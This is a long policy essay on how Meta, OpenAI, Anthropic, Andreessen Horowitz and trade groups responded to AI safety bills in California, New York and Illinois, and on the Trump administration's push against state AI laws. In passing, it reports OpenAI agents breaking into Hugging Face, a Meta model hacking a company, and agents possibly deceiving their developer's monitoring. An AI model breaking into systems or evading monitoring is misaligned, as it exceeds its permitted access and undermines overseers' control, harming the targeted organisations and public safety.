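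Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its model a month after release, and that each month the flawed model stays available carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses the ability to cause a disaster. If the company runs the model itself, it fixes the flaw straight away, and the total risk is 0.1 per cent. If the weights are open and copies stay in use for three years, the risk is about 3.5 per cent, or 35 times as high.

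Legal exposure wouldn't have risen in the same proportion. An honest oversight might have met SB 1047's standard of reasonable care. A company like Meta had a harder problem, because it knew in advance that other people would remove its safeguards. OpenAI could cite its filters and refusals as evidence of care, while Meta would have had to show that its model was safe enough without them.

In *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published by Understanding AI the week Meta released Llama 3.1, the journalist Timothy Lee considered how the bill would affect Meta. Because it held developers responsible for many modified copies of their models, he thought Meta might have to stop publishing its largest models to comply. He compared this with making truck manufacturers certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb. He added that a model that helps attackers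 may help defenders more, but he couldn't tell whether a court would count that benefit when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. He expected cautious company lawyers to assume the worst, and the market to end up with strong closed models and much weaker open ones.

Lee accepted that the truck comparison fails if large models threaten human survival. He traced the bill's strictness to Dan Hendrycks, the head of its main co-sponsor, who thought it 80 per cent likely that powerful AI would pose an existential risk. Llama 3.1 fell below the bill's computation threshold, so the bill could have applied only to Meta's later models, and Lee thought cheaper computing might keep those exempt too.

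### Meta's letter and its rivals' letters

Meta first spoke publicly about state AI regulation on 25 June 2024, in a five-page letter to Wiener that it also sent to Newsom's staff. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reports that Meta had mostly left public comment to trade groups until then. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote that Wiener's bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. He argued that it would make developers liable for events they weren't equipped to prevent, so they would stop publishing models and startups would have fewer to build on.

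Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a further objection, that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill required. Nobody had agreed on standard tests. But when Meta released Llama 3.1 four weeks later, it reported experiments on whether the model helped volunteers carry out cyberattacks or plan chemical or biological attacks, and it found no significant help. Meta could evidently run tests of this kind, and would have had favourable results to show a court.

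His point about liability was stronger, but incomplete. Meta couldn't control copies of a model after release, but it could decide whether to release the model, and it could first test a version with the refusals removed. The AI Alliance, which Meta had helped to found, wanted the bill to limit developers' duties to cases where they had control. For open weights, those duties would have ended at publication, when most of the risk begins.

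Wiener replied that some people in the industry opposed any AI regulation "no matter how limited or narrow". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another co-sponsor, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that the companies were worried about liability, which he called "alien to tech".

Other companies' positions suggest that opposition to the bill didn't depend on open weights. Google kept its best models closed but objected in the same month as Meta, warning that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI, whose best models were also closed, opposed the bill, while Musk supported it even though xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model that March. Releasing open weights gave Meta a better argument than Google had, but Meta might well have opposed the bill without them.

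### LeCun's disbelief

The most vocal critic at Meta was Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. The Nation (2024) reported that in June he asked whether SB 1047 meant the end of the Californian technology industry. In July, in a post reproduced by Fortune, he wrote that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI". The Nation also quoted him as saying that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die".

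LeCun thought the danger was imaginary, at least for now. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, some from Meta, urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun answered that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", according to VentureBeat.

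LeCun's premise that large models can't help to cause a catastrophe is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would kill open source. If he was right, nobody would be able to sue Meta for a catastrophe, and the bill would have cost it little more than testing, audits and paperwork. To hold both views, LeCun had to expect officials to act on imaginary dangers, or lawyers to advise their companies as if officials would. That fear about regulators is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from his view of the technology.

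Yann LeCun was probably sincere. In 2019, more than three years before the first Llama, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people. He already had a stake in the company as an employee, but the article predates its open-weights strategy. He also conceded that Meta would survive the bill, a point its lobbyists might have left out.

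His sincerity didn't make him a good forecaster. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had also hacked a company. Neither incident was a disaster on the scale that SB 1047 described, but both count against the view that people who worried about cyberattacks in 2024 had lost touch with reality.

### What Zuckerberg said Meta gained

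In an essay released with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his reasons for publishing weights, several of them openly commercial. A company that sells access to its models loses customers if it gives the models away, but Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising. "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

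Zuckerberg also expected releasing Llama openly to save Meta money. Meta had earlier published the designs of its servers and data centres, suppliers had standardised on them, and he said this had saved the company billions. He hoped Meta would benefit similarly from outside developers improving Llama. He also complained that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed AI models as well.

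Meta likely also benefited because free models push down the prices OpenAI and Google can charge for theirs, which costs Meta nothing because it wasn't selling any. Stigler argued that industries often seek this kind of advantage from the state, but Meta only needed the state not to intervene.

Zuckerberg also defended open models on principle, arguing that they would spread the benefits of AI to more people and stop power from concentrating in a few companies. Like Andreessen in the manifesto, he saw no conflict between the public's interest and his firm's. He may have been right, but Meta gave up little by being open in 2024, so its openness is weak evidence of how much it would have sacrificed for the principle.

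Andreessen was also a director of Meta during the fight over SB 1047, having joined the board in 2008, when the company was called Facebook. Meta pays its outside directors partly in shares, so he had a stake in the company as well as in the startups that built on its free models. The firm he co-founded claimed to speak for Little Tech while he helped oversee one of the largest technology companies in the world. Meta and the firm made similar arguments about liability in their letters, but so did many people with no link to either. His board seat isn't evidence that he coordinated the letters.

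### The case from people without Meta's stake

On 8 August 2024, Mozilla (2024), the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener a joint letter. They supported the aim of responsible development but thought the bill would harm open-source developers, and they wanted each party's responsibility to match its ability to cause or reduce harm. Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models. EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains and studies them, and Mozilla had spent 25 years fighting large technology companies. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla compared AI with the early internet, which had also become closed and consolidated, and said the bill would make AI "less safe — not more".

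Lina Khan was an even less likely ally for Meta, because she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which was suing the company as an illegal monopoly. In July 2024 she told an audience at Y Combinator that open-weight models help smaller companies bring their ideas to market, Understanding AI reported. She was not opposing SB 1047 in those remarks.

Academics had a practical interest in open models, since researchers can't examine the inside of a model they can reach only through a company's website. *Open Letter*, led by Berkeley academics and carrying 228 signatures, asked for a veto and said the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". Some academic critics also had business interests in AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, had co-founded the AI company Databricks, and Andrew Ng, who called the bill an attack on open source in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers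 at Risk*, ran a fund that starts AI companies.

Zoe Lofgren, who led the Democrats on the House Science Committee, cited official advice that the government should monitor models with public weights but not restrict them for now. She also pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced models in Europe. Her example makes the threat to withhold models more credible, though Meta could withhold a free model from Europe more easily than OpenAI could give up paying customers there.

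Some of the bill's supporters accepted that it might stop open releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped", Zvi Mowshowitz told Lee. He was assuming that the risks were large, but another argument for holding back assumes less. A developer that keeps its weights private this year can still publish them next year, but it cannot undo a release it regrets.

How much that matters depends on the size of the worst harm. Suppose open access to a model is worth $1 billion a year to the public, there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and a year of closed use would certainly reveal it. Waiting a year costs the public $1 billion. If the ability would lead to a $500 million cyberattack, waiting prevents an average of $5 million in damage, so the developer should publish. If it would lead to a pandemic that does $1 trillion in damage,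 waiting prevents an average of $10 billion, so the developer should wait. SB 1047 put both disasters under the same rule, though the case for open weights is much stronger when the worst harm is the cyberattack.

Waiting also saves less if somebody else publishes a similar model in the meantime. Stoica predicted that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but the Chinese developers still did very well. Two years later, Zuckerberg was still writing that American open models should become the best in the world.

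### Meta closes its best model

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that such concerns were premature. Zuckerberg thereby also conceded the premise of SB 1047 that some models may be too dangerous to publish.

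Axios reported that in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from a new and very expensive laboratory under Alexandr Wang. Meta kept the weights private. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop and trained partly on Muse Spark's output. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, the company also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. But Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Muse Spark would stay closed. The two reports are consistent only if Meta planned to open version 1.2 and keep the other versions closed.

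A company might keep its strongest model private and publish weaker ones out of either a cautious belief in openness or commercial interest. The timing fits commercial interest a little better. Meta was open while it trailed OpenAI, closed its best model when it hoped to catch up, and turned back towards openness after its new models fell short. Nolan suggests that the turn back was partly an attempt to regain momentum and reassure investors, and that openness gave Meta a political argument for government support.

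A law like SB 1047 would also have threatened Meta's open releases less in 2026 than the company had feared in 2024. The bill would probably not have covered Muse Glimmer, because a model that runs on a laptop is very unlikely to have reached the $100 million training cost threshold, and a model that learns from another model's output isn't a copy of it. Only the planned release of Muse Spark 1.2 would have raised Meta's 2024 concern again.

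Zuckerberg's argument changed to suit Meta's strategy. *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published with Muse Glimmer, treats AI safety as a question of who holds power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win unfairly, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. He opposes restricting what individuals can do with AI because restrictions would concentrate power, "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths". E/acc's founders expressed the same fear of concentrated power in 2022 and 2023.

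The courtroom comparison only works if the opponent can respond. Defenders can patch software, but a pathogen can spread before anyone has a vaccine. Zuckerberg treats biology separately and asks for "additional humility". He observes that bad actors could have made harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. One reason may be that few people had the skill, and a capable model might remove that obstacle.

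Instead of restrictions, he proposed that laboratories share unfinished versions of new models with the government and lend engineers to protect critical infrastructure. He said neither step would slow innovation. Anthony Aguirre, a critic quoted by Fortune, thought that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause.

In the essay, "everyone" gets superintelligence mostly through Meta, which will supply each person with an agent, offer free versions, and auction extra computing power to those who want more. None of that requires public weights, so the case against restrictions, which in 2024 rested on the freedom to download a model, can now be made equally well for a closed model. This plan also leaves Meta's users as dependent on Meta as Zuckerberg once complained of being on Apple.

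### Four committees and $65 million

Meta's opposition to state AI laws grew while it was moving away from releasing the weights of its best models. In 2024 it wrote letters and relied on trade groups. By 2026 it had created four political committees to fight state AI regulation and planned to spend $65 million that year, according to Platformer. These committees are separate from Leading the Future, the federal super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helped fund.

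*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker that links to a campaign against AI money in politics, compiles figures from federal, Texan and Illinois election filings. On 22 June 2026 it showed this:

| Committee | Where | Money |
|---|---|---|
| American Tech Excellence | Not tied to one state | $45 million, dormant |
| META California | California | $20 million, dormant |
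| Forge the Future | Texas state races | $1.37 million from Meta in February |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Illinois | Advertisements, mailers and voter contact in four races |

The two dormant committees account for the whole $65 million. Actual spending came to $1.9 million, about 3 per cent of the plan. If the Texas committee spent everything Meta gave it, roughly half a million dollars went to Illinois, mostly before that state's March primary. The total may be higher, because some state spending appears in filings only in bulk. The tracker doesn't list the candidates. The press reported in February that the Texas committee would support Republicans and the Illinois one Democrats, the party in control of each state.

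When Meta announced the California committee in August 2025, it said it would back candidates of either party who favoured lighter regulation of technology, especially AI. A committee can influence legislators without spending much, because they know it has the money to spend. For Meta, $65 million is about three and a half hours of 2024 revenue. A firm that expected even a modest loss from state laws would have had reason to spend that much, so the sum isn't evidence of conviction.

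The growth in Meta's opposition is evidence against open weights as its main reason, but it isn't decisive. Meta set up its first committees before it launched Muse Spark, while it was still publishing Llama's weights, and it may have wanted to keep the option of publishing its best models again. States also proposed many more AI laws in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, which would have worried even a company with no open models.

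Platformer says that Meta also wants its committees to fund lawmakers who will allow new data centres despite strong public opposition. Zuckerberg's essay has a section on data centres, in which he promises local jobs and cheap electricity and mentions a $50,000 bonus for teachers in the Louisiana parish where Meta is building. Meta would need data centres, and legislators willing to approve them, even if it never published another model's weights.

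## Why did SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act meet a different reception?

Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047 in 2024. Other organisations formally opposed SB 53, the weaker bill Senator Wiener introduced in 2025, but these three did not. New York's RAISE Act met more resistance, but OpenAI supported that law too after Governor Kathy Hochul cut it back. Both bills dealt with the same dangers as SB 1047 but dropped most of what would have cost companies money. These changes should therefore have satisfied companies that opposed SB 1047 only because of its cost, but not opponents of all AI regulation.

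### The three laws compared

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had written against the bill. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow its advice on disclosure and incident reports. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

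New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in the same month. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later lost a race for Congress. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
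|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Before release | Test the model, take reasonable care, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment | Same, with the measures described "in detail" |
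| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | No rules of its own |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, though some summaries allow $3 million for a repeat |
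| Liability for harm | The state could seek damages, including over some modified copies | None added | None added |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, twice SB 1047's damage threshold.

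SB 53 sets no standard for what a safety framework must achieve. A large developer must write, publish and follow its own, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. A company that promises less therefore has fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking. Frontier developers with lower revenue must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and the languages it supports.

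### What each bill lost

Legislators weakened SB 53 before it reached Newsom. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also stopped the Attorney General from changing who the law covers and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

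The cuts hardly changed the vote. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047. In the Assembly, opposition fell from 16 votes to 7. The positions of Newsom, who signed the bill, and the laboratories changed more.

In New York the cuts came after the legislature had voted:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
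|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release | Forbidden if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, or perhaps $3 million for a repeat |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regulator | No dedicated office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for |

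Hochul asked for these changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She first wanted to replace nearly all of the text with California's, and the legislators kept what they could of the original. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that pressure from the technology industry led to the changes. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had backed a campaign for a veto that summer, but no evidence links a particular cut to a particular company.

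One change addresses a complaint that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had made about SB 1047. If someone else modifies a model and something goes wrong, the original developer may say in its report that its information is incomplete, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Not every change helped the industry. The RAISE Act gave the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules, while California's legislators had taken a narrower power away from their Attorney General. Early drafts of the RAISE Act required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law does neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The legislature probably dropped those provisions itself before the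 June vote.

### Endorsement, silence and opposition

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and before the final votes. It still preferred federal rules, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other laboratories already followed, and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

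SB 53 also gave Anthropic three things that legislators had refused it in 2024: 15 days to report an incident, whistleblower rules limited to employees, and no duty on cloud providers to check their customers. The law contains nothing like the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed that year. When Anthropic listed the improvements it still wanted, it asked for more detail about testing and for regulators who could update the rules, but not for liability.

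OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom, without mentioning SB 53, to accept federal or European commitments in place of California's rules. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, also warned against a liability regime that would push small developers out of the state, and against an AI version of California's environmental review law, which critics blame for slowing construction.

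Accounts differ on OpenAI's role in the debate over SB 53. Government Technology named Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, but IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, citing Politico, reported that neither company had opposed it in public. The companies may have lobbied privately, which would make both accounts roughly right. Lehane's proposal would have gutted the bill without calling for its defeat.

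After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI praised the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and a Meta spokesman called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI qualified its praise with "if implemented correctly". The committee's list includes Google as neither a supporter nor an opponent.

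Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz was less favorable toward SB 53. In Lima-Strong (2025), *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, he credits the law with "thoughtful provisions" for startups but faults it for "regulating how the technology is developed". In a statement that Government Technology quoted, he said the biggest danger was the precedent, which would lead to a "patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

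Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, asked Newsom to veto SB 53. Lima-Strong notes that their members include some of the same laboratories. A laboratory can therefore speak politely about a law while its trade group lobbies against it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Did the 2024 objection still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable | Endorsed before the vote | No |
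| OpenAI | Opposed, because a state was regulating | Proposed substitutes, then welcomed the law | Yes |
| Meta | Opposed, because of liability for open models | No formal position, then welcomed the law | Mostly not |
| Google | Opposed | No formal position | Partly |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, because of liability, vagueness and startups | Still critical, because of regulated development and a patchwork | Partly |
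| Trade and business groups | 19 organisations opposed outright in June 2024 | 5 opposed outright, 4 unless amended | Partly |

In New York, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law that Hochul signed. Anthropic's Sarah Heck said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". Hochul had already agreed on the cuts to the bill by then, so the companies' support doesn't show whether they backed the version the legislature had passed.

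### Who relented when the cost fell?

Meta's response to SB 53 was consistent with its arguments in 2024, when it objected to being held liable for what other people did with its models. SB 53 adds no such liability, so someone who believed in open models and someone protecting Meta's strategy would both have softened their opposition. The change therefore doesn't show whether Meta was motivated by conviction or financial interest.

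OpenAI's change is more informative. In his August 2024 letter, Jason Kwon had objected mainly to regulation by a state. SB 53 is a state law too, and it sends summaries of companies' risk assessments to a state emergency office. If state regulation had been OpenAI's main concern, the company should have objected nearly as much in 2025. It was friendlier to a law that cost it less, which suggests that cost and legal exposure mattered more than Kwon acknowledged in the letter. SB 53 does partly address Kwon's concern, since the emergency office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

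Andreessen Horowitz kept up its criticism after it had little direct stake left, since almost every company it had funded was exempt from the main duties. A young laboratory with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, would owe at most a short notice when it released a model. If the firm had cared only about what this law would cost its companies, it should have lost interest.

The remaining explanations are principle or fear of what would come next. The firm had argued since June 2024 that lawmakers should punish misuse and leave development alone. But in December 2025, less than three months after McCune criticised SB 53 for regulating development, it proposed that Congress make developers publish basic facts about their models. The firm was willing to bend its principle for a national rule, so it seems to have objected more to states making the rules than to disclosure itself.

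The patchwork argument would have more force if states were writing very different laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with one state's law costs a developer $1 million a year, and that each additional state with the same law adds $50,000. Fifty identical laws would cost $3.45 million, while fifty unrelated ones would cost $50 million. Hochul moved New York towards the cheaper case by using California's text. The remaining differences, such as a 72-hour deadline in one state and a 15-day deadline in the other, are manageable because a company can apply the stricter deadline everywhere. As the laws stand, the cost of a patchwork falls on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, not on the startups McCune mentioned.

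He may still be right that laws are getting stricter, since Illinois has added audits to California's model. The test doesn't show whether the firm fears the cost of stricter future laws or simply distrusts regulators.

### Opposite complaints about small companies

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they objected that the bill left out small developers, arguing that small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build dangerous models too. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes and for the bill to excuse developers when unaffiliated companies had substantially modified their models.

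Andreessen Horowitz, however, liked the protection for small companies. Financial interest predicts this split quite well, because large companies gain if their smaller rivals must follow the same rules, and a venture fund gains if they don't. But the trade groups could also cite Newsom, who had made a similar point about small models in his veto message, and the experts he appointed, who had warned against choosing targets by company size. OpenAI was an exception to the split, a large company that asked California to exempt small developers.

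The Flasher Barricade Association and the California Land Title Association were on the list of opponents in June 2024 but not on the one for SB 53. If they had opposed the earlier bill out of a general dislike of new liability, they had no reason to oppose SB 53, which created none.

### Other reasons the laboratories relented

The laboratories were already doing much of what SB 53 required. Anthropic said so, and Lehane told Newsom that many of the requirements California was considering were similar to those in Europe's code, which OpenAI intended to sign. On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major laboratory to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan described how Anthropic already evaluated cyber, biological and other risks.

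But supporters of SB 1047 had also said that it wrote existing promises into law, and OpenAI and Google opposed it anyway. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a laboratory's precautions were inadequate. The companies avoided that outside standard in 2025, because under SB 53 the state mostly checks that a laboratory has published its precautions and taken them. So the explanation from existing practice doesn't really conflict with the financial one, since existing practice is one reason the companies had little money at stake.

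A veto of SB 53 was also less likely because Newsom's own experts had recommended the approach, which made opposing the bill less useful. According to the California State Senate press release, the experts also found that evidence of weapons risks and of models escaping control had grown between March and June 2025. A company that expects a law to pass loses nothing by welcoming it, so OpenAI's and Meta's remarks on the day of signing are weak evidence that they wanted it. Anthropic's endorsement is stronger evidence because it came while legislators could still have voted the bill down.

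The companies also had less reason to attack SB 53 if they expected federal relief from state laws. OpenAI had asked the White House for such relief in March 2025, and it introduced its letter to Newsom by warning that state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). McCune ended his comments on SB 53 by mentioning encouraging talks with Congress and adding, "More to come." A later bipartisan House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have made large developers disclose catastrophic risks and barred states from regulating model development for three years. That exchange would appeal to a laboratory that already discloses its risks.

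This makes the concession test less conclusive for the laboratories. They may have taken their opposition to state laws to Washington rather than dropped it, and President Trump signed his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the same test in reverse, because it restored the outside audits that legislators had cut from SB 53 to satisfy that bill's opponents. Anthropic supported SB 315 at a small cost to itself. Even a $5 million annual audit would cost the smallest company subject to the full duties no more than 1 per cent of its revenue.

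The American Enterprise Institute generally favours free markets, yet its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. People can evidently be sceptical of regulation and still accept laws like these, so a general belief in markets is a weaker explanation for opposition to them.

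California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover AI auditors. SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to set the requirements for independent verifiers of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Nair (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed both, together with bills on child safety and AI-assisted biological threats. It did so on the day Newsom signed the two audit bills, too late to have much influence on the outcome.

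### OpenAI asks for more

OpenAI had made a more surprising request on 21 August 2026, two years to the day after Kwon signed his letter against SB 1047. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security standards throughout development.

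The request came a month after the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer's monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but whether the agents' conduct fits is debatable. Legislators had limited some categories to cases of actual harm to satisfy the bill's opponents.

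Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal might create a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. Under the present law the advantage would be small, because the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI's main rivals can afford to comply, and smaller developers would be exempt from those duties unless legislators lowered the threshold.

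The request is the clearest case of a company asking for a costlier state law than the existing one. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so apart from any alarm over the attack, it had a commercial reason to want competitors to bear the same cost.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Musk had supported SB 1047, but his company xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district judge refused to suspend that law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI wins on the ground that the state can't force such disclosures, opponents of SB 53 could make the same argument against it.

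Laboratories have also found that they can still face liability under older laws even when it is removed from a new one. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November 2026 to halt further development. Four days later California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. He calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed above safety.

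Neither claim depends on a special AI statute. Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that existing law can deal with harm from AI, and it can cite Bonta's suit as evidence. But Bonta is suing a developer over what happened while it was testing its own models, and Midha had wanted developers to have no liability at all. If Bonta wins, keeping liability out of SB 53 will have helped the industry less than it hoped.

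## Who in the Trump administration pushed to override state AI laws?

OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz spent months in 2025 lobbying Washington to override state AI laws. Their main ally in the government was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and stayed at his own investment firm while in the post. Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks on the policy, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until a month before Trump appointed him.

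### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks was an early executive of PayPal, with Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast about technology and politics. In 2024 he held a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his house in San Francisco. That December Trump named him special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, a job the press called "czar".

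He took it, at his own request, as a "special government employee", a temporary adviser who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 12 months and keep an outside job. Scott Kupor, a senior figure at Andreessen Horowitz who needed Senate confirmation to run the federal personnel office, had to give up more. Fortune (2025) reported that he would resign from the boards of some of the firm's funds.

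Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own investments unless they get a waiver, and the White House gave Sacks two. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, quotes the first, on cryptocurrency, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own. He kept stakes worth less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, which the White House considered too small to affect his work. But for someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8 per cent would be $38 million.

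The second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in xAI, Meta and similar companies, and the White House said he had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99 per cent of the holdings that might pose a conflict of interest. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) later identified 449 remaining stakes in companies with ties to AI from his filings.

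The two figures differ mostly because of how the White House classified the companies. It labelled 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware makers, although 41 of the companies had "AI" in their names. It reasoned that many of the software companies didn't yet use AI materially in their core business, but conceded that many probably would. The filings omit the value of the stakes and the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't tell whether Sacks gained or lost by taking the job.

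Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth" and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict. Trump had fired that office's director a month before the first waiver, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

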